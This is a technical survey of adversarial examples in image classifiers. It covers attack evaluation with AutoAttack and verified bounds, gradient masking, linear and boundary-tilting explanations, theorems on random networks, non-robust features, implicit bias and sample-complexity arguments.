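FAB, a white-box attack, did not break a single image, while Square Attack, a random search that does not use the model's weights, beat the best gradient attack by 12 points. This was also the worst result for targeted DLR in the study. The other three attacks had larger failures. On the model where each did worst, cross-entropy trailed the best attack by 89 points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. If an evaluator can run only one of the four, targeted DLR is the safest choice.

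Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. In practice, people easily treat a fixed test as conclusive, which is risky. Carlini and colleagues had already objected to off-the-shelf evaluation because researchers developed the existing attacks and their default settings on existing defences, so the attacks may fail on a new one. They recommend an adaptive attack, designed after studying how the particular defence works. They also warn that a defence can overfit to an attack used in its training. A public standard test encourages similar overfitting, since researchers can adjust a defence until it passes.

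AutoAttack also has gaps. It runs cross-entropy from only one starting point, whereas the logit-squeezing defence failed only after thousands of restarts. It includes no transfer attack and no attack that uses only the predicted label, so defences that distort the scores could appear more robust than they are. A label-only method such as the Boundary Attack would bypass that distortion but require many more queries. Models with random components need a modified version of AutoAttack. For these, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step and omit FAB, because its results lie so close to the decision boundary that the randomness undoes them. With those changes, accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure in seven of nine tests.

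The 18.50% accuracy for the defence by Xiao and colleagues is probably still too high, because random search accounted for most of the reduction. Gonçalves and colleagues note that later research found obfuscated gradients in this defence. Such overestimates hardly matter for a naturally trained model, because AutoAttack already reduces its accuracy to zero.

### Where proof sets a lower limit

For some networks a verifier can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy by calculating how far the logits can move anywhere in the ball. If the correct logit stays highest even in the worst case, no perturbation within the radius can change the label. Robust accuracy then lies between the verified figure and accuracy under attack:

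verified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

An MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues in Croce and Hein's audit comes with such a proof at an l∞ radius of 0.3. Its verified accuracy is 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor broken. The model classifies 98.38% correctly without an attack, so at most 506 of those images are breakable. AutoAttack broke 442, at least 87% of the breakable images. The published accuracy under attack was 96.38%, which is more than two points too high.

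Square Attack alone left accuracy at 93.97%, while the best white-box attack left it at 94.88%. So this model fails the check that white-box attacks must beat gradient-free ones, although its robustness is proven. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on seven of the other eight MNIST models and tied for strongest on the eighth. A model can fail this check and still be robust, because a failure shows only that the gradient attack is too weak to trust.

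PGD did worse when Tjeng and colleagues checked it with an exact solver on small networks. It missed between 11% and 43% of the breakable images in their MNIST models. The networks and attacks differ, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much better AutoAttack is. But together they suggest that errors of a few points in measured accuracy are normal for robustly trained models, even when nothing looks wrong.

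Most networks have no useful lower bound. Carlini and colleagues note that verification is often intractable even for networks of modest size, unless the designers trained them to be easy to verify. A proof also covers only the images tested.

### A disrupted gradient in 2026

New papers still report high accuracy figures that come from failed attacks. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by having them guess a class, partly at random, and rewarding correct guesses. Under l2 PGD at a radius of 7.0, a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 55.77% accuracy, compared with 5.00% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

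In Zou and colleagues' own transfer test, perturbations from the ordinary network cut the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%. They conclude that their training disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them, which is gradient masking. Their measurements along the attack's path are consistent with this. For the ordinary network, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the attack kept moving in a similar direction. For the reward-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled out.

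Another check is to compare norms using only the published tables. Every CIFAR-10 perturbation within an l∞ radius of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, so the l2 ball of radius 2.0 contains all of them.

| Attack on the reward-trained network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 15.76% |
| l2, 2.0, which contains the ball above | 69.05% |
| l∞, 16/255 | 4.18% |
| l2, 3.5, which contains the ball above | 65.52% |

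Robust accuracy in the l2 ball cannot exceed 15.76%, so the l2 attack at 2.0 missed adversarial examples for at least 53% of the test images. Zou and colleagues interpret the gap between the norms as evidence that their training defends against attacks that use the full gradient rather than its signs, but the 15.76% limit holds regardless of why the attack failed.

The length of the gradient may be the reason. An l2 step divides the gradient by its length, and software usually sets a minimum for the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If a very confident network has a gradient shorter than this minimum, the step shrinks with it and the attack barely changes the image. The sign step used for l∞ has no such minimum. Zou and colleagues don't test this possibility, but dividing the logits by a constant before the attack would test it.

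The same attack also seems to have failed on an ordinary network. Zou and colleagues report that a naturally trained ResNet-18 has 46.08% accuracy at an l2 radius of 7.0, which is fourteen times the usual radius and enough to change every pixel value by 32 levels. They attribute this to smoother representations in deep networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. But PGD reduced the accuracy of MadryLab's ResNet-50, a deeper network that also has residual connections, to 0.14% at a radius of 0.5.

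## Why many tiny pixel changes add up to a wrong answer

Dong and colleagues attacked ResNet-56, a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network. For the median image, a short gradient attack found a misclassified neighbour about half a pixel level away. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is still the usual starting point for explaining why such errors are so close and so easy to find. A classifier adds up contributions from thousands of pixel values, so thousands of tiny changes that all push the output the same way have a large total effect.

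### The linear argument

Take a classifier that computes one score, wᵀx, and chooses between two labels by its sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by wᵀδ. Under an l∞ limit of ε, the largest change comes from the FGSM step, δ = ε · sign(w), and its size is

ε Σ_i |w_i| = εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and all its entries are equally large, so each is 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018. At ε = 8/255, each pixel value then moves the score by less than 0.0006, but together they move it by

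0.0314 × 0.018 × 3,072 ≈ 1.74

Random noise of the same size per pixel has far less effect. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and their total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε times the length of w, or about 0.03. The aligned perturbation shifts the total by √3,072 ≈ 55 times that standard deviation. Noise would reach even a tenth of the aligned shift in the harmful direction only about once in 70 million random draws. This is why the Gaussian noise tested by Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy less than their adversarial changes, even though it was sixteen times as large.

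Equal weights favour the attacker most. In general the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which falls to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight. For weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution it is about 80% of √n, or 44 for CIFAR-10. So the weights must be spread over many pixels for the argument to hold, but they don't have to be equal.

Linearity also makes the search easy. The gradient of a linear score is w at every point, so one backward pass gives the attacker the signs of all 3,072 weights, which a random search would have to guess.

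### Growth with the number of pixels

The effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, n, as Goodfellow and colleagues concluded, but only if the weights keep their size as images get larger. Normally the weights shrink, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to n, so that a neuron's output has the same typical size however many inputs it has. The typical weight size, m, is then proportional to 1/√n, and εmn grows only as √n.

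The table compares the two assumptions for equal-sized weights, with ε = 8/255 throughout.

| Images | Inputs | Shift if each weight stays at 0.018 | Shift if the vector's length stays at 1 | Aligned shift ÷ random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 85 | 12.2 | 388 |

Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies the shift by 49 under the first assumption and by 7 under the second. The advantage over random noise is √n under both assumptions.

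Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the second result from one neuron to deep networks. The first-order gain of an l∞ attack depends on the l1 norm of the input gradient. They proved that at initialisation this norm grows as √n for a very wide class of feedforward ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of architecture. The gain grows at the same rate under other norms if the attack radius increases with image size to keep the change per pixel the same. Under l2, for example, the gradient's length stays roughly constant while the radius grows as √n.

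The proof covers only untrained networks with the standard random weights, and it addresses the first-order rise in loss, not whether the predicted label changes. The evidence for trained networks is experimental. The dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary training and training on PGD images, but it weakened and eventually disappeared with stronger regularisation (penalties that keep the gradient small). Gradient sizes also differed greatly between training and test images, so the researchers suggested that networks may return to something like their initial state away from the training data.

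If the length of the gradient doesn't depend on n, an attacker should need about the same l2 radius on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. If instead each weight keeps its size as n grows, the ImageNet radius should be seven times smaller. In MadryLab's results, a radius of 0.25 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.34% on CIFAR-10, and a radius of 0.5 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 2.98% on ImageNet. These results fit growth with √n much better than growth with n, although the two tasks differ in too many other ways for a clean test.

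Large images are not inherently harder to classify robustly. We can enlarge a CIFAR-10 image by copying every pixel into a 2×2 block and dividing each weight equally among the four copies. The score of every ordinary image stays the same, and so does the largest shift an attacker can cause, although n has quadrupled. Random initialisation instead gives the four copies independent weights of about half the original size, which doubles the attacker's shift. So the √n growth comes from how networks are initialised and from training that fails to correct it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reach a similar view by noting that neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, which ought to help a classifier. They dispute explanations that blame the data, because these assume that the data spread out over all input dimensions, which images do not.

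### Signs of linearity in trained networks

A deep network isn't linear, so the argument needs evidence that trained networks are close enough to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along its FGSM direction and plotted the logits of a maxout network. The logits followed long straight segments, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε. At least along that line, adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, so an attacker doesn't have to find a precise point.

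"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests whether a deep network makes the same mistakes as a linear one. It compares a maxout network with a softmax classifier that has no hidden layers, using adversarial images made for the maxout network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores peak at particular points and fall with distance, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. The gap supports the linear account. But with nine possible wrong labels, 54.3% is still far above chance, so something besides linearity probably leads different models to make the same mistakes.

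An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted one member. Averaging the networks would have removed the errors if they came from quirks of individual models.

The RBF network is their example of a model nonlinear enough to resist. FGSM caused 55.4% error on it, but its average confidence was only 1.2% on the mistakes, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears, because a single FGSM step cannot distinguish a robust model from one whose nearly flat scores hide the gradient. Han and Rubinstein's support vector machines, which also used sums of bumps, hid the gradient in this way while their decision boundary stayed in the same place.

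### Tilted boundaries

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin reject the linear explanation for three reasons. They find the formal argument unconvincing, describe classes of images on which linear models are not vulnerable, and think the adversarial images of digits that fool logistic regression look very different from the images that fool deep networks on ImageNet.

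High dimension makes a classifier vulnerable only when the attacker's changes add up across pixels and the evidence in the image mostly doesn't. For example, one class might consist of uniformly dark images with every pixel at 0.25, and the other of uniformly bright images with every pixel at 0.75. A linear classifier that averages the pixels puts its boundary at 0.5. If its weight vector has length 1, an attacker who changes each of the n pixels by ε can shift the score by ε√n, but each image's score is 0.25√n from the boundary. Both grow at the same rate because the evidence in these images adds up just as the attacker's changes do. The attacker therefore needs ε = 0.25, or 64 brightness levels, however many pixels there are.

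Images of a class occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation is that adversarial examples exist when the class boundary lies close to that surface. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) attributes these examples to a boundary that tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary.

Suppose the data have two coordinates. The first, a, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second, b, varies between −0.01 and 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of a + kb has 100% test accuracy whether k is 0 or 50, because 50b is always between −0.5 and 0.5. But the distance from the point (1, 0) to the decision boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 1 when k is 0 and about 0.02 when k is 50. An attacker can therefore fool the second classifier with a change about one-fiftieth as large.

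According to Tanay and Griffin, the amount of regularisation controls the tilt. With very strong regularisation, the classifier comes close to simply picking the class whose average image is nearest. With very little, it overfits the training data by tilting, and strong adversarial examples appear. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

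Work on exactly solvable models supports the emphasis on geometry. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) derived the error of linear classifiers on Gaussian data whose features differ in variance and in how easily an attacker can change them. Defending the classifier in some directions reduces its accuracy, but defending it in others does not, even though the model is linear and the dimension is very large.

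The objection shows that having many pixels does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable, but small pixel changes can still add up to a large change in the output. A tilted boundary can be perfectly flat, as in the two-coordinate example, and FGSM then finds the shortest l∞ route across it. The tilt explains why the weights point in directions along which ordinary images barely vary, and the linear argument explains why small changes in those directions have such a large effect.

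### Networks with random weights

Since 2020, a series of theorems has shown that adversarial examples don't require training or any particular data. These theorems fix an input x, draw the network's weights at random from a Gaussian distribution, and take the label from the sign of a single output f(x). With high probability, a perturbation of length about

‖x‖/√n

then flips the label. This quantity is the root-mean-square pixel value. If that is about 0.5, the perturbation is no longer than the change from altering one pixel value by half its range, whatever the size of the image. (The theorems leave out constant factors, so 0.5 is only an order of magnitude.)

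Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest version of the reasoning. They scale the input so that ‖x‖ = √n, and show that three things are very likely:

1. The output f(x) is no larger than some constant.
2. The length of the gradient is also about constant.
3. The gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √n.

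A step of constant length along or against the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign, and that length is tiny compared with √n. For ReLU networks, one fixed direction would work for all inputs in place of the gradient, much as one pattern and its negative worked for every digit in the logistic regression example.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They stress that it applies even to tasks for which a robust classifier exists, so the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the task. Later work relaxed their conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covered deeper networks whose layers need not get narrower. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed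 the upper limit on width and required the output to be nearly linear only along the gradient. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended the one-step result to convolutional networks.

| Theorem | Random networks | Main conditions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; each layer far narrower than the last | Many tiny gradient steps |
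| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | Width less than exponential in n; for ReLU, also somewhat above n | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; no exponential gap between layer widths | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | Widths grow without limit, at any rate | One gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation | Fixed depth; channels don't increase much between layers | One gradient step |

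In most rows, the length is ‖x‖/√n up to a constant factor. Daniely and Schacham's bound has an extra logarithmic factor, and Montanari and Wu's two-layer theorem has a factor that must grow with n but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

These results are for very large networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. With two hidden layers and a largest width of 3,072, this minimum has more than 500 digits even if C is 1. The effect also appears in networks of ordinary size. In experiments by Bubeck and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer, one gradient step flipped the label for all 10,000 samples once the width and the number of inputs were above about 50. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, behaved the same way at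 larger sizes.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the result reverses for very deep networks. When the number of layers grows as a power of n, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so it has no adversarial examples but also can't tell images apart.

The theorems about convolutional networks fit real image classifiers less well than their titles suggest. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks, but gave no way to find them. The distance guaranteed for every input shrinks as the number of channels at each position grows, but a colour photograph has only three. Daniely and Mehalel get the full ‖x‖/√n only when the number of channels, including those of the input, exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the number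 of positions. Typical image networks also expand three colour channels to dozens in their first layer, which conflicts with the condition on growing widths.

### Why the theorems don't settle the trained case

A ReLU network without bias terms has a convenient property: f(x) equals the dot product of x with the gradient at x. If the function is close to linear around x, the attacker needs a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. As a share of the image's own length, that is

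|f(x)| / (‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x‖) = |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between the image and the gradient. In a random network the gradient has nothing to do with the image, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. For 3,072 inputs, the cosine is typically about 1/55. The boundary is close because the network has no information about what it is classifying.

Training raises the score of the correct class on real images, and could in principle align the gradient with those images so that the cosine between the two no longer shrinks as n grows. Theorems about random weights don't rule this out. Bartlett and colleagues list whether networks stay nearly linear after training as an open problem.

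The available measurements suggest that ordinary training doesn't move the boundary far. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, scaling every image to a length of 28 so that ‖x‖/√n is 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. MadryLab's trained ResNet-50s also lost nearly all their accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, close to a typical root-mean-square pixel value. These results match the scale the theorems predict, but a tilted boundary could produce errors at the same distance for a different reason, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

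### Where curvature comes in

One gradient step is enough for networks with random weights, but often not for trained ones. At 8/255, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks keep far more accuracy under FGSM than under PGD. On Inception v3, single-step and iterated perturbations pointed in largely different directions. The two attacks would be identical if the loss were purely linear, so linearity can't be the whole explanation at the usual radii.

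The linear approximation may still explain most of the errors. ResNet-56 misclassifies the median image at a perturbation of about a sixteenth of 8/255, and the approximation is much better over such a short distance. FGSM can do badly at 8/255 because it overshoots the nearest error. On this reading, curvature is mainly a problem for the one-step attack and does not cause the vulnerability.

Curvature can also help the attacker. If the loss bends upwards along some direction, it rises faster than the gradient predicts, as it does near the saddle point in the two-pixel example. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, a single step fell far short of the loss that an iterated attack reached, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that the first-order term dominated in their experiments. The findings may differ because of the networks and radii used. Both concern how much the loss rises, and an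 attacker needs only enough of a rise to change the label.

A 2026 study varies curvature directly, though not the curvature of the loss with respect to the image. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used activation functions with an adjustable bend. One of them is

x / (1 + exp(−αx))

which is the common Swish function when α = 1. Its largest second derivative is α/2, so a larger α means a sharper bend. They trained networks adversarially at 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, for three training methods and, on CIFAR-10, two architectures. These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

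| Activation | Largest second derivative | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish (α = 1) | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ReLU | infinite, at the kink | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Adjustable Swish (α = 14) | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The comparison within the Swish family is the most informative because only α changes. It shows a gain of 6.7 points. The pattern is looser across different functions. ELU bends more sharply than GELU and does much worse, so the largest second derivative can't be the only thing that matters. Each setting also had just one training run.

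Yu and colleagues explain the peak by saying that too little curvature makes a network nearly linear and limits what it can represent, while too much makes the loss change sharply as the weights change. The first half of this explanation is doubtful because the adjustable function equals 1/α times ordinary Swish applied to αx, so rescaling a network's weights can reproduce the effect of any value of α. In principle, all values of α therefore allow the same set of classifiers, and α must affect the result through the starting point and course of training. The evidence for the second half is indirect, because they measured the sharpness of the loss on naturally trained networks and the accuracy under attack on adversarially trained ones.

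The study is therefore at most suggestive about why ordinary classifiers fail. A better bend in the activation function adds a few percentage points to the accuracy of a network that already gets about 50% under attack. Testing whether curvature causes near-zero accuracy would require varying α in naturally trained networks and measuring how far each image is from the nearest misclassified input.

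## Why ordinary training leaves models open to attack

Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a wrong answer, but only if the weights make the model sensitive to them. Training could in principle find weights that are hard to exploit, but ordinary training doesn't. Researchers have variously attributed this to patterns in the data, the kinds of solutions gradient descent tends to find, a shortage of training images, and the geometry of the classes. More than one of these explanations can be right.

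### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary classifiers fail under attack because they learn patterns in photographs that predict the class well but that people can't see. A small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using them.

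For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they call any function f from images to numbers a feature, after scaling it to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

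A small example shows why relying on such a feature makes a classifier more accurate. Suppose each image has two independent coordinates with Gaussian noise. The first averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is better evidence of the class because its averages are two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40.

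| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, l∞ radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates, weights 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| First coordinate only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The sensitive direction here carries the best available information about the class, unlike in the tilted-boundary example. A classifier that ignores it is therefore necessarily less accurate.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

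To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, say a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Use a small targeted perturbation to make a naturally trained network label the image "cat".
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

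The new label was either random or set by a fixed rule. Random labels have almost no relation to what a person sees in the image. Under the fixed rule, every dog is labeled "cat", every cat is labeled as the next class, and so on, so a network that learned the visible content would get nearly every test image wrong.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
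|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. So the perturbations must contain patterns that help to classify unaltered photographs.

The same patterns could explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

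Another of their experiments removed the fragile patterns from the training data. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy and substantial robustness. When they repeated the procedure with a naturally trained network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This is good evidence that the training data affect robustness, but the hard part, determining which patterns to keep, still required adversarial training.

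Torp and colleagues provide more recent support. They reversed adversarial training to push face recognition networks towards non-robust features. The networks still recognised people well in new photographs, and more accurately than networks with other privacy defences. An attacker who tried to reconstruct recognisable faces from one of the networks trained this way succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 84% for an ordinary network. A network can apparently recognise people from patterns that mean little to a human viewer.

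### Two critiques of the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations contained visible patterns that a network could learn from. For example, a perturbation towards "cat" might make an image look very slightly more like a cat. Goh trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images using only provably robust features. Its accuracy on real images was 23.5% after training on the random labels, but 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-rule labels.

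Leakage therefore accounts for part of the random-label result, but it doesn't seem to contribute to the fixed-rule result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that many adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. The attack looks for an image that one network assigns to the wrong class while ten other networks, trained separately, still label it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 8/255:

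| Attack used to make the images | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks nearly always fool the target network. But a network trained on Nakkiran's images learns to call dogs "cat", as a person would. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network learned the visible pattern more often than the hidden one (40.4% against 23.7%). In an l2 version of the test, it learned the hidden pattern more often (33.2% against 27.3%), so which pattern a network learns more often depends on how the images are made.

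Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no fragile patterns. Every image is almost uniformly black or white, with pixels near −1 or +1, and one label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier withstands any l∞ change up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one pass through the data. But by the time it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, it failed on almost every test image under changes of 0.01, because it had memorised the mistakes.

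In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would leave these features in place. They add that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer, which fits their view that shared features cause transfer. Their reply seems fair, but they concede that their explanation is partial. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the two kinds and calls examples that don't directly exploit such features "adversarial bugs". It is still unclear how much of a network's near-zero accuracy under PGD each kind explains.

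### Training that misses robust solutions

Gradient training can converge to a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved this for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result from training points to new images, and to much larger training sets.

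Frei and colleagues consider data that form k tight or moderately noisy clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres point in nearly perpendicular directions and, for inputs with n coordinates, have length √n. They are therefore very far apart, and a robust classifier should be easy to build. It needs only one hidden unit per cluster, active only near that cluster, so the output near any input depends on one direction.

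The alternative is a single linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all the centres, each with a plus or minus sign according to its label. It also gets the labels right, but its score is sensitive to all k directions at once. For 100 tight, perpendicular clusters in 3,072 dimensions, an attacker starting at a cluster's centre needs an l2 change of about 28 to fool the first classifier but only 5.5 to fool the second.

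Training leads to something like the second. An earlier theorem says that once a network of this kind has fitted its training set, further training with infinitely small steps moves the weights in a particular direction. In the limit, they satisfy the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² over θ, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point i

A network with small weights can still have a decision boundary close to the data. Frei and colleagues prove that every network satisfying these conditions classifies new data well. They also prove that, if both labels have a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation of length about √(n/k) changes the network's answer, however wide the network is. Apart from its sign, the same perturbation works for every image and on every network that training could reach, which matches the way real attacks transfer between networks.

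The proof assumes clusters so well separated that a linear classifier labels almost every point correctly, which is far from true of photographs such as those in CIFAR-10. It also assumes that the networks have only one hidden layer. In experiments, however, Vardi and colleagues found that their perturbation still worked on training sets larger than the proof covers.

The bias also depends on the network's activation function. Min and Vidal proved that the same kind of training finds robust solutions on clustered data when the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026). Gradient descent alone therefore can't explain the vulnerability.

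Smorodinsky and colleagues raise a different concern, that training may move toward a robust solution too slowly to get near it. They studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, at 0, but the remaining distance after t steps is typically proportional to 1/ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million, and then to a trillion to halve it again. They expect larger networks to converge no faster, which is plausible but a big extrapolation from two units.

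### Too few examples

Robust learning may need more data than ordinary learning. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple Gaussian model, one training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as the square root of the input dimension.

Suppose, for example, that each image has 3,072 values. The average image in the first class is a pattern of +1s and −1s, and the average image in the second class is the negative of that pattern. Each value also has noise with a standard deviation of 3.7. The learner reverses the sign of the training examples from the second class, averages them with those from the first to estimate the first class's pattern, and uses the result as its weights.

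| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, l∞ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% |

When a linear classifier is trained on one example, its weights are mostly noise. On an ordinary image, the errors in its 3,072 weights largely cancel, so it still works. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε can make those errors add up instead. The attack can shift the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise roughly triples that sum. Training on nine more examples removes most of the noise.

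Extra training data also appears to help real networks resist attacks. RobustBench lists two adversarially trained networks from the same 2020 paper, both using the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has 57.14% accuracy under attack, and the one trained with extra images has 65.87%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rises, from 85.29% to 91.10%.

Adversarial training produces much more robust networks than ordinary training does from the same images, so a shortage of data does little to explain why naturally trained networks have almost no robustness. It is a good explanation, however, for why defended networks are not more robust.

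### Is some vulnerability unavoidable?

Some theorems apply to every classifier, regardless of how it is trained. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied points spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres. If a classifier mislabels even a small fixed share of these points, most of the others are close to a mislabeled point, at a distance that shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues applied similar geometry to images in a cube, assuming that no class is too concentrated in a small part of it.

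On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Widening a region that contains a few per cent of the points only slightly is therefore enough to make it cover a large share of them. A round cap grows more slowly than any other shape, so a classifier is least vulnerable when all its mistakes lie in one such cap.

CIFAR-10 images are probably very far from evenly spread over a sphere. If they were evenly spread, with a typical pixel value of 0.5, a classifier with 4.5% error would have at least 24% of images within an l2 distance of 0.5 from a mistake, so its robust accuracy could not exceed about 76%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of defended and ordinary models, lists a network with 95.51% ordinary accuracy and 87.28% under AutoAttack at that radius. Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness, but it would have to be wrong by 11 points here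 to be consistent with an even spread.

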